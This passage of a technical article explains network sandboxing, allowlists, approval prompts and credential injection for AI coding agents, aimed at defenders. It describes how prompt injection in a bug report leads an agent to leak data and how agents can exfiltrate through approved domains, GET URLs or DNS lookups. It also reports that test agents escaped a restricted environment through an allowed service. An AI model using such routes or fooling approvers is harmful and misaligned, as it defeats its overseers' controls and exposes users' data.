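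3. It tries to remove order 1042 with a DELETE request to api.orders.example. The connection succeeds because the shop has approved the host, but the rule doesn't allow DELETE. The proxy refuses the request and logs the method and path.

NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* shows the same three outcomes with GitHub's API. Its policy uses a preset instead of a written rule. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* defines three presets: "read-only" allows GET and two similar methods, "read-write" adds POST, PUT and PATCH, and "full" allows every method, including DELETE.

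The line "enforcement: enforce" is easy to forget. Without it, the proxy would log the DELETE request and still forward it, because these rules default to "audit" mode. The request to ParcelPing would still fail, since audit mode still blocks hosts that aren't listed. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to find out what an agent normally does, which makes sense for a new policy if somebody remembers to change the setting later. In the full example at the end of the schema reference, the npm entry has the "read-only" preset but no enforcement line. If the documented default applies, the proxy would log an attempt to publish a package but wouldn't stop it.

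OpenShell's rules for ordinary web APIs cover a request's method, path and query parameters, but not its body. A policy that allowed the agent to send email through Postmark would therefore have let through the hidden recipient that postmark-mcp added to the request body. OpenShell's rules for MCP servers can limit an agent to certain tools but, according to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, can't yet restrict what the agent passes to them.

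To check the request body, the shop would have to add middleware, NVIDIA's term for a component that inspects, edits or blocks outgoing requests. The built-in example looks for and removes keys that begin with "sk-", a common format. NVIDIA doesn't guarantee that it will catch every such key, and it wouldn't remove a customer's phone number.

### Defaults in Codex, Copilot and Claude Code

Most developers use whatever limits come with their agent. The companies' own documentation gives these defaults:

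| Product | Network access | Preapproved destinations | Who may add one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | On during setup, off while the agent works | None | Whoever configures the environment |
| Codex on the user's machine | Off for commands | None | The user, within any limits an administrator sets |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | On, behind a firewall | Hosts that Copilot needs for GitHub, plus a recommended list | Repository administrators, unless the organisation locks the setting |
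| Claude Code on the user's machine | On until the user turns on the sandbox, which asks about each new domain | None | The user, or the organisation through managed settings |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | Limited to an allowlist | Anthropic's default list | Whoever configures the environment |

Codex has the strictest defaults of the three, but its cloud version has a gap. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that setup scripts run with full internet access before the agent takes over. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that user-configured secrets are available during setup and removed before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from the agent. But the malicious axios release contacted its server about a second after installation began, and a similar package installed during setup could have access to both the secrets and an open network.

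On a user's own machine, one setting switches Codex from no network access to unrestricted access. To limit commands to certain domains, the user also has to turn on a separate proxy feature, which is off by default. A developer who changes the first setting to get a single API working may not notice the proxy feature.

Copilot's limits depend more on who runs each project. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced settings that let an organisation manage the firewall for all its repositories. By default, though, each repository's administrators can still add to the list of approved destinations or turn the firewall off. An entry on the list can cover one folder on a host without covering the others.

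Claude Code's local sandbox covers the shell commands that the agent runs. Anthropic warns that it doesn't cover built-in tools, MCP servers or hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain moments). An MCP server can therefore contact a new domain without triggering the sandbox's prompt. To cover everything, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a sandbox or container.

### Approving a new endpoint

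When OpenShell blocks a request to an unlisted host, the request appears in a terminal window for the operator, the person in charge of the sandbox. If the operator approves it, OpenShell immediately adds the endpoint to that sandbox's policy, and the approval lasts until somebody deletes the sandbox. Writing the endpoint into the policy file also makes it available in later sandboxes, so NVIDIA suggests doing this only for endpoints the agent needs regularly.

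NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an optional feature that lets the agent draft the new rule. When a request is blocked, the agent proposes a host, port, program, method and path, with an explanation. A developer outside the sandbox accepts or rejects the proposal and can send back a reason, which the agent can use to write a narrower rule.

For ParcelPing, the agent might propose a single POST path and explain that it needs to notify customers. Both the proposal and the explanation could be accurate, but the developer would learn nothing from them about who runs ParcelPing. A hijacked agent could also write a convincing explanation. NVIDIA therefore tells developers to base their approval on the rule itself and treat the explanation as background.

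More often, developers approve destinations through a prompt on their own screen. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, warns in the sandboxing guidance that people get used to such prompts and approve them without reading them. An agent that opens twenty unfamiliar websites during one task could trigger twenty prompts in a few minutes.

Asking once per destination reduces the number of prompts, but the red team objects to that too: "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." It recommends a new approval each time an action would break the sandbox's limits. For example, the shop might approve ParcelPing for a test message to an invented number, and that approval would also cover a later request containing the whole customer list.

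Taken literally, this advice conflicts with NVIDIA's own product, because one approval in OpenShell covers all later requests to that endpoint until somebody deletes the sandbox. It could also make habituation worse. If an agent makes 30 calls a day to five unlisted hosts, approving each call means 30 interruptions, while approving each host means five. Putting the four hosts that the agent uses every day on a narrow allowlist might leave two or three prompts, which somebody could plausibly read.

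The red team recommends roughly this combination of narrow allowlists for routine work, prompts for the rest, and a company-wide list of forbidden destinations that users can't override. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its own staff. Its sample settings allow OpenAI's domains and a Microsoft login page, and block the text-sharing site pastebin.com. Codex needs approval to reach unfamiliar domains.

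### Letting software approve or block

Codex can send approval requests to a second agent instead of the user. The reviewing agent looks for destructive actions, lasting changes to security settings, attempts to find credentials, and signs of data theft. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, needs sufficient user authorisation to approve high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier reviews the hosts that a command needs, according to Anthropic. Either reviewer could misjudge an unfamiliar address, since models accepted many disguised malicious addresses in the MalURLBench tests.

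Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building company agents, can check each tool call with an outside security system before the call runs. The agent sends the system the user's message, the conversation so far, a description of the tool and the input values for the call. The system replies with an instruction to allow or block the call.

In Microsoft's sample request, an agent is about to email a customer with a hidden copy to hacker@evil.com, and the sample reply blocks the call because of that address. The check would have missed the similar postmark-mcp theft, because that tool added the hidden recipient after the agent had called it.

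If the security system doesn't reply within 1,000 milliseconds, the agent proceeds as if the answer were "allow". This keeps agents working during an outage, but it also lets every action through when the system is slow or broken. Codex instead blocks the action if its reviewer fails or runs out of time. Codex's approach seems better for calls that send data to a new API, because an agent can retry a blocked request, but the shop can't take back a customer's phone number. The external security system also receives the conversation, so its operator is another supplier that needs approval.

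### What to ask about the supplier

An approval prompt usually shows a host name and perhaps a command, so the person answering it can judge only whether the request fits the task. Before the shop relies on ParcelPing, somebody should find out who runs the company, what data it needs, how long it keeps that data, whom it shares it with and how the shop can stop using the service. The reviewer should also check the domain's age and the address in the official documentation, though neither shows how ParcelPing handles data.

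The review can also change the design. For example, the shop could look up parcels on its own machines and send ParcelPing only the phone number and the text. It would then approve ParcelPing's host without giving ParcelPing a key to the order system.

If the shop is in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to the phone number. Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data on another's behalf is a processor. The shop may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and Article 28 requires a contract that states, among other things, what data the processor handles, why and for how long. If ParcelPing is outside the EU, the rules on transferring data abroad may also apply.

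The agent in the example sent a real customer's number before any contract existed. If GDPR covers the shop, that test probably violated it, even if ParcelPing is honest. An invented number would have avoided the problem. Many providers include the required terms in their standard conditions, so the contract may take only minutes, but someone with the authority to accept it must do so.

Since 17 January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has also required banks, insurers, investment firms and most other regulated financial companies to keep a register of all their contracts for information and communication technology services from outside providers. They must give this register to their regulator on request. They must also assess a provider before signing, with stricter rules if the service supports a critical or important function.

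DORA's definition covers services that a provider supplies on an ongoing basis. One test call to a free API probably falls outside it, but a bank that sends fraud warnings through ParcelPing every day would have to register the contract. DORA doesn't cover ordinary online shops. Neither law seems to require anything for an agent that occasionally looks up public exchange rates without sending personal data. A bank could check its register against the log of an OpenShell proxy, because a regular destination with no matching entry may point to an unregistered contract.

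### Keeping the key away from the agent

Even after the shop approves ParcelPing's host, the agent might send ParcelPing the key to the order system by mistake or because somebody has hijacked it. Credential injection addresses this by keeping the real key out of the sandbox. In OpenShell, it works like this:

1. The shop stores the key outside the sandbox, together with the host, port and paths for which the key is meant.
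2. The agent receives a placeholder, a piece of text that is useless anywhere else.
3. The agent writes its request as usual, with the placeholder where the key belongs.
4. The proxy compares the request's destination with the stored one. If they match, it swaps the placeholder for the key and forwards the request. Otherwise it returns an error.

In NVIDIA's example, an agent that searches YouTube puts the placeholder in the web address, and the proxy replaces it with the real key before the request leaves.

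The fourth step is separate from the network policy. If the shop has approved ParcelPing but stored the order-system key only for api.orders.example, a request to ParcelPing that contains the placeholder fails. NVIDIA tells users not to fix this error by loosening the network policy. A prompt injection that gets the agent to print all its settings would reveal only the placeholder.

This protects only the keys the shop has moved. If a copy of the order-system key stays in the project's settings, the agent can still read and send it. The proxy also has to decrypt the traffic to make the swap, so OpenShell refuses by default to combine stored keys with connections it can't inspect.

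The larger limit is that the agent can still use the key at its intended destination. A hijacked agent could read every order through the proxy without seeing the key, then send the orders to any other approved host. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, calls such a proxy a confused deputy in an interview for *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026). The term describes a program that uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who shouldn't have it.

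Thakker also warns against sharing one key among all agents behind the proxy, because no one can then tell from the logs which agent did what, and against running the key store on the same machine as the agent, because the secret is then still on that machine. He recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, so that a leaked copy soon stops working. The proxy becomes a valuable target, as with LiteLLM routers that hold a company's provider keys.

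### Broken tasks and old entries

Default deny breaks legitimate work until the approved list includes every destination the agent needs. OpenAI says finding the right domains "might take some trial and error", and its preset list, "Common dependencies", is meant to shorten that search. According to an early 2026 version of NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, OpenShell's default policy covered everything Claude Code needed but nothing for Codex, so Codex couldn't even reach its own model until the user wrote a new policy.

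The cause of a failure may be hard to find. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that tests against a share-trading API failed because the server was unreachable. Another user replies that some programs ignore the proxy unless the developer tells them to use it. Another report describes failures while the agent was working, even though internet access was on. These complaints are unconfirmed, but they suggest why a developer might give up and allow every destination. Copilot handles this better in one respect. It adds a warning to the proposed code change when the firewall blocks a request, according to GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025).

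A finished list still needs maintenance. Services move to new hosts, as Docker and GitHub did in 2025, and the agent's work then stops until somebody adds the new address. Removing old entries is less urgent, so it is easier to neglect. One of the 71 domains on OpenAI's preset list is rubyforge.org, which belonged to a code-hosting site that closed in 2014. The entry does little harm while a trustworthy owner holds the domain. If the registration lapsed, as camanjs.com's did, and someone else bought the domain, the allowlist would already let agents connect to the new owner's site.

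Wildcards reduce this work but allow connections to hosts that nobody has looked at. OpenShell accepts *.example.com but rejects *.com and a bare asterisk, whereas Codex's local proxy accepts a bare asterisk, which permits every public host the user hasn't forbidden. For some types of connection, an OpenShell wildcard also permits DNS lookups for any matching name. NVIDIA warns that a hijacked program could send data out by hiding it in those names, even if the lookup finds nothing. The SolarWinds trojan used DNS lookups in this way.

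### Approved services that pass data on

OpenAI illustrates the danger of open access with a GitHub bug report that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them and sends the project's latest change to an outside test site. The "Common dependencies" list would block that request because the site isn't on it. But the list includes github.com, where an attacker can have an account. If the agent can post to GitHub, it can put the same data in a public comment, and the network log will show only github.com.

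The preset list probably also covers subdomains, because it contains only npmjs.org, while npm serves packages from registry.npmjs.org. If so, the entry for githubusercontent.com also permits the host that served the malicious script in the tj-actions attack, and the entry for azure.com permits addresses that Microsoft assigns to its cloud customers' own machines. *What domains should I add to my allowlist*, by PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security, says more generally that data can leak through commonly approved domains. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's test agents escaped a restricted environment through a service they were allowed to use.

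Codex users can limit the damage by allowing only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which stops the agent from posting a comment. An agent can still put data in the address of a GET request, but the request would have to reach a server whose logs the attacker can read. The restriction also blocks APIs that need POST, such as those of most messaging services.

OpenShell's path rules allow a finer distinction if the shop writes them carefully. One of NVIDIA's examples permits POST requests to /repos/*/issues on GitHub's API so an agent can file bug reports. The asterisk can match several parts of a path, so this rule covers every project on GitHub where the agent's account may file a report, including an attacker's public one. If the shop replaces the asterisk with its own account and project name, the agent can file reports only there. The shop should also check who can read those reports, because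 anyone can read them in a public project.
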